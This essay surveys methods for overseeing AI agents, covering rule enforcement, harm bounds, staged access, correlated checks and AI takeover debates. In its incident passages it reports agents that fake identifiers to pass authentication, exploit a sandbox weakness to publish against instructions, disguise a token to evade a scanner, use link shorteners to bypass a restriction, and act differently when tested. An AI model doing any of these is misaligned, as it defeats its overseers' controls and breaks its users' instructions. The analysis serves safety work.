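In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues explained why some safety properties are also unenforceable. They distinguished actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One of their rules forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure. A mechanism can enforce this rule by blocking logins, even though it can only observe the failure and the clock. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of time after each request. No mechanism of this kind can enforce it, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes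 and the mechanism cannot stop time.

A company would have the same trouble with a rule that its agent must start a replacement server within five minutes of shutting down the old one. The company can often rewrite such a rule to apply to an action the software controls. In this case, the software could block the agent from shutting down the old server until the replacement is running.

Some rules also depend on a judgement that may be wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which extends this theory to AI agents, gives the example of whether a message contains personal data. A program can check exactly whether an address is on an approved list, but a rule against sending personal data is only as reliable as the person or model that recognises it. To keep such judgements small, *ActGov* has a language model label particular facts, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted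 email. Fixed rules then use these labels to decide whether the call may run, so a wrong label can still produce a wrong decision.

### Checking the plan before the first action

Some systems restrict the order of an agent's actions as well as the actions themselves. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language for writing such rules and a method for checking them while the model generates its tool calls. A shop could use such a rule to require an identity check before every refund.

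An agent may follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that models made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes after software blocked the direct one. The shop's rule would therefore also need to require that the identifier came from the customer. The survey adds that methods that check an agent as it runs give guarantees about only the next step or next few steps.

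In *proof-carrying code*, which Schneider discusses as an alternative to monitoring, a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a given rule. A computer checks the proof before running the program. If the proof is correct, the program needs no monitoring for violations of that rule while it runs.

Software can prove that a plan written by a large language model follows formal rules, even though nobody can yet prove much about what the model itself will do. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a structured plan, which a verifier checks against such rules before the first tool call. The software then enforces the plan, and if it blocks an unsafe action, the plan gives the agent a way to continue. On several benchmarks, the system violated none of the rules and completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives.

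*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks before each action can also raise an agent's success rate, because they prevent it from silently corrupting data that it needs later in the task. But a proof shows only that a plan follows the written rules, so a plan that deletes backups can pass if no rule covers them.

### A bound on the probability of harm

A developer could forbid any action whose probability of causing harm exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 5 per cent, instead of listing forbidden actions. But that probability depends on how the world works, which nobody knows for certain.

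Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee. Each member has a different theory that fits the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others may outweigh the one who correctly foresees a disaster. If it uses the highest prediction of harm, its estimate can't be lower than the correct member's. It can safely ignore only members whose theories the evidence has made very implausible.

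Their method turns this into a calculation:

1. Give each theory a starting probability, called its *prior*.
2. Update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
4. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts, and block the action if this exceeds the threshold.

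Suppose the company's agent wants to delete some stored data, and the software considers four theories about the storage system. The figures are invented.

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The system keeps deleted data for a month | 70% | 0.1% |
| It keeps deleted data for a day | 20% | 1% |
| The deletion also removes some backups | 8% | 30% |
| The deletion also removes every backup | 2% | 90% |

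The weighted average chance of harm is about 4.5 per cent, so a threshold of 5 per cent applied to the average would allow the deletion. If α is 0.05, the software keeps the third theory, because 8 per cent is more than 0.05 × 98 per cent, and drops the fourth, because 2 per cent is less than 0.05 × 100 per cent. The highest prediction among the remaining theories is 30 per cent, so the software blocks the deletion.

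With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the calculated bound for any action. This guarantee holds if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. If the four theories began with equal priors of 0.25, an α of 0.05 would give a guarantee of about 80 per cent. A guarantee of 99 per cent would need an α below 0.0025. The fourth theory would then stay and the bound would rise to 90 per cent, so more confidence in the bound means more blocked actions.

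The proof uses the fact that if a theory is true, the reciprocal of its probability never rises on average as evidence arrives. The chance of this reciprocal ever growing twentyfold is therefore at most one in twenty. So with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the true theory's probability never falls below a twentieth of its prior. When that holds and α is smaller than a twentieth of the prior, step 3 always keeps the true theory, so the highest prediction can't be lower than the true theory's.

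The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. If none of the listed theories had included the possibility that deleting a storage volume could also delete its backups, the software could have approved the PocketOS deletion with great confidence. Somebody must specify what counts as harm, although the theories can include uncertainty about what the specification means. The software must also calculate the probabilities, but it can only approximate them for any realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the approximation.

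They tested the method in a simple game. The agent chose up to 25 times among ten options with unknown average rewards, and the game "exploded" if a reward was too high. With a very small α, the software blocked nearly everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With an α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. With values in between, the method performed about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse, so the test gives no clear reason to prefer it in practice.

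The threshold also applies to each action separately, so permitted risks add up. If each action in the game has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have a 93 per cent chance of causing one.

### Anticipatory oversight

A user usually wants an agent to do more than avoid harm. In the philosophical paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose that the user write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. Their running example is an agent that manages email and meetings for the head of a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would defeat the purpose of having it.

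| Part of the agenda | Possible entry for this agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Sort messages, draft routine replies and arrange meetings |
| Boundaries of authority | Do not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
| Values and other considerations | Students should be able to get supervision |
| Conditions for escalation | Ask before acting on a request unlike any earlier one |

The agent works within the agenda, and the user later inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round. Suppose the agent declines meetings whenever the calendar is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of the refused requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The user had not realised that she needed a rule giving students priority. She notices the pattern when she inspects the week's records, and adds one.

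This part of the method corrects mistakes afterwards, which works because a student can usually have another appointment. It works less well in another of their examples, where the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to six people, each time for a plausible reason. Inspection can prevent further disclosures but can't undo those already made, so the limit on sharing manuscripts has to be in place from the beginning, preferably in software.

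Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless something makes the agent follow it. For that, they rely on training, restrictions built into the agent, and outside containment such as sandboxes and tripwires. Boundaries and some escalation conditions can be enforced as limits. Values mostly remain instructions, because no simple program can check whether an agent has given enough weight to the students.

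One objection is that this approach creates an illusion of control. A company can point to a documented agenda and a file of inspection records even if nobody reads the records and the agent ignores the agenda. Baum and colleagues concede that their approach does not prevent this illusion, but reply that it makes the illusion easier to recognise, because the agenda must contain reasons and not just a checklist, the inspections must examine patterns across many actions, and the user has to answer for the results even if she followed the procedure.

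The reply is weak if nobody outside the company looks. But Baum and colleagues' account of control requires the agent's behaviour to change when the user's reasons change, which suggests a useful test. The head of the research group could add a rule, run the agent on copies of old messages, and see whether it acts differently. If it does not, the agenda has no effect. Baum and colleagues also insist that people put off using agents that cannot meet their conditions where the risk is high.

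### Describing the harm and the surroundings

The main weakness of fixed limits is that someone has to specify the harm and describe the agent's surroundings well enough for the limit to cover it. Anthropic had not banned form submissions by the model that sent the false police tip, so even software that enforced Anthropic's bans perfectly would have let the tip through.

A correct rule can fail because its author overlooked a way around it. Schneider warns that his rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. An agent without an email tool may be able to send data in a web address or publish it with a piece of code. Claude's use of link-shortening services to get around a web restriction was a failure of this kind. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) lists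 similar failures, such as a program that can reach a device without passing through the monitor.

The agent's environment may also differ from its description, as happened in Anthropic's misconfigured test environments and at PocketOS, where a stray token gave access far beyond the staging environment.

More capable agents make these gaps more dangerous. Understanding AI argues that the methods organisations use to supervise people should also work for agents, even those capable of scheming. A reader objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out. Claude Mythos Preview's later attack on a university's server supports this concern, since a sandbox is also software and may have similar flaws, although the attack was not a sandbox escape. Researchers also study *control protocols*, which restrict a model in case it is untrustworthy.

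A company can rely less on the sandbox by keeping dangerous credentials out of it. An agent that escapes cannot use a password that was never stored there unless it finds a copy elsewhere.

Listing the permitted actions instead of the forbidden ones also helps. If the list's author forgets an action, the agent has to stop or ask, which is usually less serious than the agent being able to do something the author forgot to ban. This doesn't help when the permission is as broad as running any command, or when a permitted action has an effect the author didn't know about, as deleting a volume could have had at PocketOS.

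## How the two kinds of method depend on each other

Blocking methods depend on corrective ones because anyone who writes a rule or trains a classifier for a gate has to know what a harmful action looks like, and people have learned much of this from mistakes. Railway, for example, began to delay deletions made through its API only after an agent had deleted PocketOS's database that way. Corrective methods in turn need something to keep mistakes small, because people can learn from a failure only if they can still respond to it.

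### From an incident to a better gate

Suppose the company's agent emails a customer a spreadsheet she asked for, and a hidden sheet in the file contains other customers' addresses. The company can use the incident to improve its approval gate in four steps:

1. Staff log the incident. They save the email, the attachment and the request that led to it.
2. A reviewer labels it. She records that the harm was a disclosure, that the customer was entitled to the visible sheet only, and that the gate approved the email.
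3. Developers turn it into two test cases. One is a copy of the email with invented names. The other is the same email without the hidden sheet, which the gate should let through.
4. They change the gate so that it also reads hidden sheets, then run all the old and new tests.

The detail in the label matters because if the reviewer had written only "wrong attachment", the developers might have blocked all spreadsheets, and they would not have had the second test case to show them the problem with doing so.

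Anthropic built auto mode's set of 52 dangerous actions from actions that employees had refused or that someone flagged later. It then tuned the fast filter to catch more of those actions, so the filter's measured miss rate is probably too low. Developers can avoid this by keeping some incidents out of the tuning and using them for a final test, though a set of 52 leaves few to spare.

Knowing why a gate fails is not always enough to fix it. Anthropic tried rewriting its classifier's instructions to stop it misjudging what users had agreed to, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

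The cycle also doesn't help the customers whose addresses were in the hidden sheet. When harming even one person is unacceptable, the test cases have to come from something other than real incidents.

### Near misses, simulations and red teams

A *near miss* is a dangerous act that happens to do no harm. The actions that Anthropic's employees refused are near misses, and any working gate produces more of them, since each correct refusal leaves a record of what the agent tried to do. These records come from real work, with real permissions and vague instructions. But they include only the actions that a person or a system caught, so a gate's refusals can't show which dangerous actions it lets through.

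Near misses are also easy to underrate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose commands had frozen. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out and never ran. OpenAI rated the case low severity. If it based that rating on the lucky outcome, the rating is the wrong label for a test case, because a similar command may run next time.

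Simulated tools let testers observe harmful acts that they could not allow in reality. In ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, a language model simulates the tools. When the agent tries to transfer money, the model generates a plausible reply from the bank, and another model checks the resulting record for harm. Testers can try many dangerous situations with little setup because they don't have to build the tools. The weakness is that the simulation can omit or misrepresent how real tools behave. If the simulated backups survive the deletion of a storage volume, an agent can repeat the PocketOS deletion and appear to have done little damage.

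The agent may also notice that the bank is not real. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can notice when they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Red teams can find in a week an attack that ordinary use might not produce for years, but they can miss failures they don't think to look for. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. Auto mode missed 5.7 per cent of the artificial attempts, about a third of its miss rate on the real cases. The two sets test different behaviours, so the gap doesn't measure how realistic the artificial attempts were. But a company that had only the artificial set would have seen a reassuringly low miss rate and learned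 little about misread consent.

### Staged access

With *staged access*, a developer gives a new system to a few users and monitors it closely before giving it to more. This tests the system under real conditions, and the small scale limits the damage it can do before a correction. Christiano's low-stakes bound is useful only if that damage is small.

OpenAI went through the whole cycle in 2026 with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things the company's existing tests had not covered. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness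 in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model, which then disguised the token to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run so far, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

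OpenAI also found that doing better on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. The cycle depends on this kind of transfer, but the company published no figures for it. Replaying old failures also gives little evidence about new ones, and the replays were imperfect because the model did not always try the same thing again.

Staged access did not prevent a permanent disclosure either, even though only OpenAI's own staff had access to the model. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure did little harm because the secret was a useful training technique rather than, for example, customers' records.

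### The dispute over the first critical attempt

OpenAI could pause its model because the model could not stop it from doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, will be able to prevent this. If such a system turned against people and won, nobody would be left to learn from the error and retrain it.

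Yudkowsky (2026) accepts in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that people learn from earlier systems, but he denies that this removes the problem and uses an example from spaceflight to explain why. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause is that fuel vapour leaked past a valve for months, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

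In his other example, a correction made later corrections impossible. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update.

Yudkowsky adds a reason that applies to AI but not to space probes. A test that people are sure to survive differs from the dangerous case because it is safe. You can't find out whether someone will look after a billion dollars by lending her ten dollars, since she can tell which sum is worth stealing. Similarly, a system that cannot overpower people has a reason to behave well, and it loses that reason once it can overpower them.

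In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) answered an earlier version of the argument. He agrees that developers have to get the first critical attempt right, but thinks they can learn a great deal beforehand from experiments and failures. For example, researchers can study how a model comes to deceive its developers while it is still too weak for the deception to be fatal. Developers also keep training models as their abilities grow, so the training doesn't have to carry over directly from weak systems to very strong ones. He also expects AI to speed up safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

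Christiano was optimistic, but he wrote in the same essay that no current plan was very likely to work without a lot of iteration. Companies can build profitable products without solving the problem, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. OpenAI had a reason to stop because the failures were visible and got in the way of using the model. A company would have no such reason if a fault stayed hidden until the critical attempt.

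OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes gradual release, or *iterative deployment*, a principle. OpenAI once expected AI to change the world in one sudden step, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, each providing lessons for the next. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may restrict some future systems to trusted users.

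Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that this account biases the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that the company's plan rests on unproven assumptions and that OpenAI should be responsible for proving them. MIRI also asks what "continuous" means, since forecasters usually use the word for progress that follows the existing trend. Even smooth progress can be too fast to learn from. If some measure of ability doubles every three months and it takes six months to get from an incident to an improved gate, each improvement is based on a system a quarter as capable, by that measure, as the newest one.

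### What each side has to assume

The approaches of Christiano and OpenAI rely on the dangerous faults appearing in weaker systems in a form that researchers can recognise. The remedies must also keep working as systems get stronger, or fail visibly while people can still respond. And successive systems must be similar enough, and arrive far enough apart, for people to finish learning from one system before they depend on the next.

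Yudkowsky's argument requires at least one fatal fault to stay hidden until a system is strong enough to win, which could happen even if ability grows smoothly. For example, a cashier might be willing to run off with a million dollars but not with less. If her employer trusted her with a little more each week, she would appear perfectly honest until the sum reached a million.

The persistence shown by OpenAI's long-running model was new, and tests designed for earlier models missed it, as Yudkowsky would predict. But OpenAI discovered it during limited use and changed the model and its safeguards before widening access, as Christiano would hope.

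Two commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about whether he had treated his critics fairly, but both described the underlying question as one of degree. People will learn something from weaker systems, and the dispute is over whether they will learn enough. Suppose an approach has a 90 per cent chance of failing at the critical attempt, and years of experiments reduce that to 20 per cent. The experiments would be extremely valuable, but the remaining risk would still be far higher than people accept when they board an aircraft.

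Nobody has a good way to measure that probability. Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has become more worried about the time available. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and a year allows very few turns of the cycle. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. Patel (2026), summarising the interview in *Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling such a system.

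In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) defines a critical attempt as the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and asks whether one has to happen. People could try to prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single system could take over. People also sometimes succeed at something complex the first time, as with the moon landing, because they could practise on similar problems with less at stake.

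That gets harder if many AI systems act together, especially when people rely on some of them to restrain the others. Even systems that don't cooperate could overwhelm people if enough of them seized power at about the same time, so the timing test also applies to recovering human control. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, but if they escape two days apart, the response to the first will have hardly begun.

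### When two checks miss the same actions

If no single method is reliable enough, a company can use several. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions. Two checks each miss 10 per cent of them, and either check can block an action on its own. The first misses 100. If the second fails independently, it misses ten of those 100, so 1 per cent of the dangerous actions get through. If it misses the same 100, they all get through and the second check adds nothing. If it misses 40 of the 100, 4 per cent of the dangerous actions get through.

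The company therefore needs to know how often the second check fails on the actions that the first one missed. The second check's overall miss rate doesn't measure this. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the professional testers were least likely to refuse the dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

The error rates also depend on how the company combines the checks' results. If the software blocks an action only when both checks flag it, two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions will together miss 19 per cent. Auto mode's slower check can only clear actions that the fast filter has flagged, which is why adding it raised the miss rate. Letting either check block an action increases false alarms instead. If each check wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless actions, together they can block up to 10 per cent.

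Checks are more likely to fail on different cases if they use different evidence. Auto mode's classifier receives an agent's actions but not its reasoning, so it can catch a model that hides a harmful plan and then carries it out. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a plan whose individual actions all look harmless. Auto mode's scan for hidden instructions and its classifier also use different evidence, so an attacker has to get past both.

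### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the arithmetic to ten techniques, each with a one in ten chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten techniques fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still one in ten, which is worse than relying on a single technique that fails once in a hundred.

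They then compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe, mostly through training. One is RLHF. The others are:

- AI feedback, in which a model instead of a person rates the outputs, following written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, in which developers find and alter a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty
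- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and developers train a stronger one on the combined result.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions could make it fail.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification (debate unclear) |
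| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Models learn early in training to fake good intentions | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
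| Judging a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Lessons from safety training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The cheap techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses. RLHF has five of the seven weaknesses, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same five plus collusion. A developer who adds either of them to RLHF may reduce errors in ordinary conditions but gains no protection from a condition that defeats RLHF. Dung and Mai cite a real example of joint failure, an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden habit of misbehaving whenever a certain trigger appeared. RLHF and two other standard training methods together failed to remove the habit.

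Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because they share only the last weakness in the table. But it is still unclear whether debate works in practice, and Dung and Mai knew of no leading general-purpose model trained with it. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but competing companies may not accept their cost.

Dung and Mai base their comparison on argument rather than measurements, and they call it exploratory. Some entries in their table are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but write elsewhere in the paper that it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a weakness won't necessarily fail on the same occasions, so nobody can calculate a combined miss rate from the table.

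They left out monitoring and testing, but consider them promising additions because these methods work so differently. An enforced limit such as a read-only account does not depend on how well a model's training carried over to new situations, but a gate that relies on a language model might, particularly if its developers trained that model the same way as the agent.

A company can measure the overlap between two of its checks by running both on its recorded incidents and counting those that both miss, but this takes a lot of incidents. If two independent checks each miss 10 per cent of incidents, both will miss 1 per cent, or about half an incident on average in a set of 52. If both actually missed 4 per cent, there would still be a 12 per cent chance of finding no shared misses among the 52.

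## Fields where harm is immediate and permanent

A company can only find out which incidents two checks both miss by counting incidents that have happened. In some fields, a single incident can kill a patient or ruin a firm, and people there had to decide what to block in advance long before AI agents were in use. The table applies the timing test to four of these fields.

| Field | How fast harm occurs | What can be reversed | Main methods |
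|---|---|---|---|
| Securities trading | Milliseconds for a trade, under an hour for a ruinous loss | A few trades at obviously wrong prices | Automatic checks on every order |
| Drugs given into a vein | Minutes | Some overdoses, if staff give an antidote in time | Dose limits and alerts |
| Weapons | Seconds | Nothing after a strike | Human authorisation, supervision, limits on time and area |
| Publication | Seconds to days | Access to the original, but not to copies | Scans and approval before release |

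### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing program, which involved no AI, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what happened in an order against the firm in 2013:

1. A technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth.
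2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.
3. When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled customers' orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg.
4. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending out many smaller ones, and was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares. But Knight had moved the code that kept count in 2005, so the eighth server carried on.

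While processing 212 customer orders, the program made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Correction failed at each stage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started Power Peg too. Knight couldn't simply reverse the trades either, because each was a contract with another investor. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30 per cent.

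The SEC had adopted the *market access rule* in 2010 to prevent accidents like this. A broker that can send orders directly to an exchange must have automatic controls that check each order before it leaves. The controls must reject any order that would take the broker or its customer past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must manage these controls directly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

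Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. But the limit existed only in a program that displayed positions after the trades, and staff had to watch the display. Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar of unwanted positions. At that rate, software that refused further orders at $2 million would have kept the loss to about $140,000.

The rule requires firms to block harmful orders in advance, but the SEC could enforce it only afterwards, by fining Knight $12 million more than a year after the loss. Such limits are unusually easy to write for trading, because an order's price and size are numbers that a program can compare with a threshold almost instantly. They still need some thought, because a control that rejects every order above the threshold would also stop a firm from selling the shares it had bought by mistake.

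### Dose limits and overridden alerts

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse enters. Typing 50 instead of 5.0 gives the patient ten times the intended dose. "Smart" pumps check the entry against stored limits for that drug. A *soft limit* triggers an alert that the nurse can override, while a *hard limit* blocks the entry.

Whether an overdose is reversible depends on the drug. Naloxone counteracts opioids such as morphine, but once a patient stops breathing, lack of oxygen can damage the brain within minutes. A nurse who checks on the patient every 15 minutes may discover the overdose too late to prevent that damage. Concentrated potassium chloride can stop the heart even faster, so many hospitals no longer keep it on ordinary wards, a fixed limit that works even if nobody reads an alert.

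Soft limits have a weaker record. *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients* (Rothschild et al., 2005) switched the pumps' alerts on and off in alternating periods. There were 2.41 serious medication errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the alerts on and 2.03 with them off, a difference that chance could explain. Nurses bypassed the drug library in about a quarter of infusions and often overrode the alerts, so the trial shows little about how well the limits work when nurses use them.

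Doctors also override many alerts when they order drugs by computer. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found override rates from 49 to 96 per cent. But an override can be the right decision. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors had overridden about 53 per cent. Nanji and colleagues reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about 53 per cent of them appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of the alerts in the study.

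A hospital could turn every soft limit into a hard one, but this would also block appropriate overrides, such as a high dose of morphine for a cancer patient who has built up a tolerance. Hard limits make the most sense at doses that no patient could need. They don't block the error when a nurse selects the wrong drug from the library and enters a dose that would be normal for the selected drug.

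### Authorising and supervising weapons

Nobody can reverse a strike that kills someone, so all the protection has to come before it. Under human authorisation, a weapon fires only at targets that an operator has selected, so the operator acts as an approval gate. Under supervision, the weapon selects and engages targets itself, and the operator can override it. The Pentagon counts a supervised weapon as autonomous because it needs no further input after activation, according to the definition in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Supervision blocks a wrong strike only if the operator recognises the mistake and overrides the weapon before it fires.

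Commanders can also limit a weapon in advance. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires testing and other measures to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. An update to the directive was pending in mid-2026, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the Pentagon should use the update to tighten the definitions, since people routinely confuse supervised weapons with other types.

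International drafts combine several methods. A group of government experts has discussed these weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records what it had provisionally agreed by December 2025. The text prohibits the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It adds that states should:

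- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself
- ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention
- ensure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself.

The last of these measures is meant for cases where the operator loses contact. A remote stop command then cannot reach the weapon, but the weapon still shuts itself down after 20 minutes.

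Limits set before a mission can become outdated during it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily but that returns to civilian service before the strike. A weapon still searching for the bus would hit civilians while following its instructions exactly. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, whose status rarely changes. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep the provisions on deactivation and on leaving changes of target to people, and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

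On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most favoured a binding agreement, but some countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. For now, the limits on any such weapon depend on existing law and the policies of the country that uses it.

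### Why nobody can recall a publication

A publisher can take down the original of a document but can't find every copy. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a file of medical records, and each has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it on request. The chance that all 1,000 delete it is about 0.004 per cent, and one remaining copy is enough to publish the file again.

Copying can also begin almost at once. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for passwords and access keys published by accident. Their search typically found each one about 20 seconds after it appeared. A thief could run the same search, so a developer who notices her mistake after five minutes has to assume that somebody has already copied the key.

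Someone whose access key leaks can cancel it and create another. The disclosure is permanent, but the thief gains nothing from it unless he used the key before it was cancelled. A patient can't replace his medical history or his fingerprints. Companies therefore need to know what kinds of secrets an agent can reach and whether a leak of each could be remedied.

The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove material that helped people get the weights, but it could not delete the copies on other people's computers.

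A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers has more ways to correct a mistake after release. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, and made the public model available worldwide again on 1 July. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn the model or made anyone use the classifier. But withdrawing the models did not take back the answers that users had already received.

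Most protection therefore has to come before release. A program can scan a file for keys and personal data and block publication if it finds any, and a person can decide whether to approve files the program can't classify. Developers can also offer a model through their own servers first and decide later whether to release the weights, since they can't undo a release.

### What Article 14 requires

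The market access rule specifies when a check must happen. The European Union's AI Act leaves more of that decision to the developer. Article 14 of the Act applies to *high-risk* systems, mainly those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or as safety components of regulated products. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

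- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to trust automated output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
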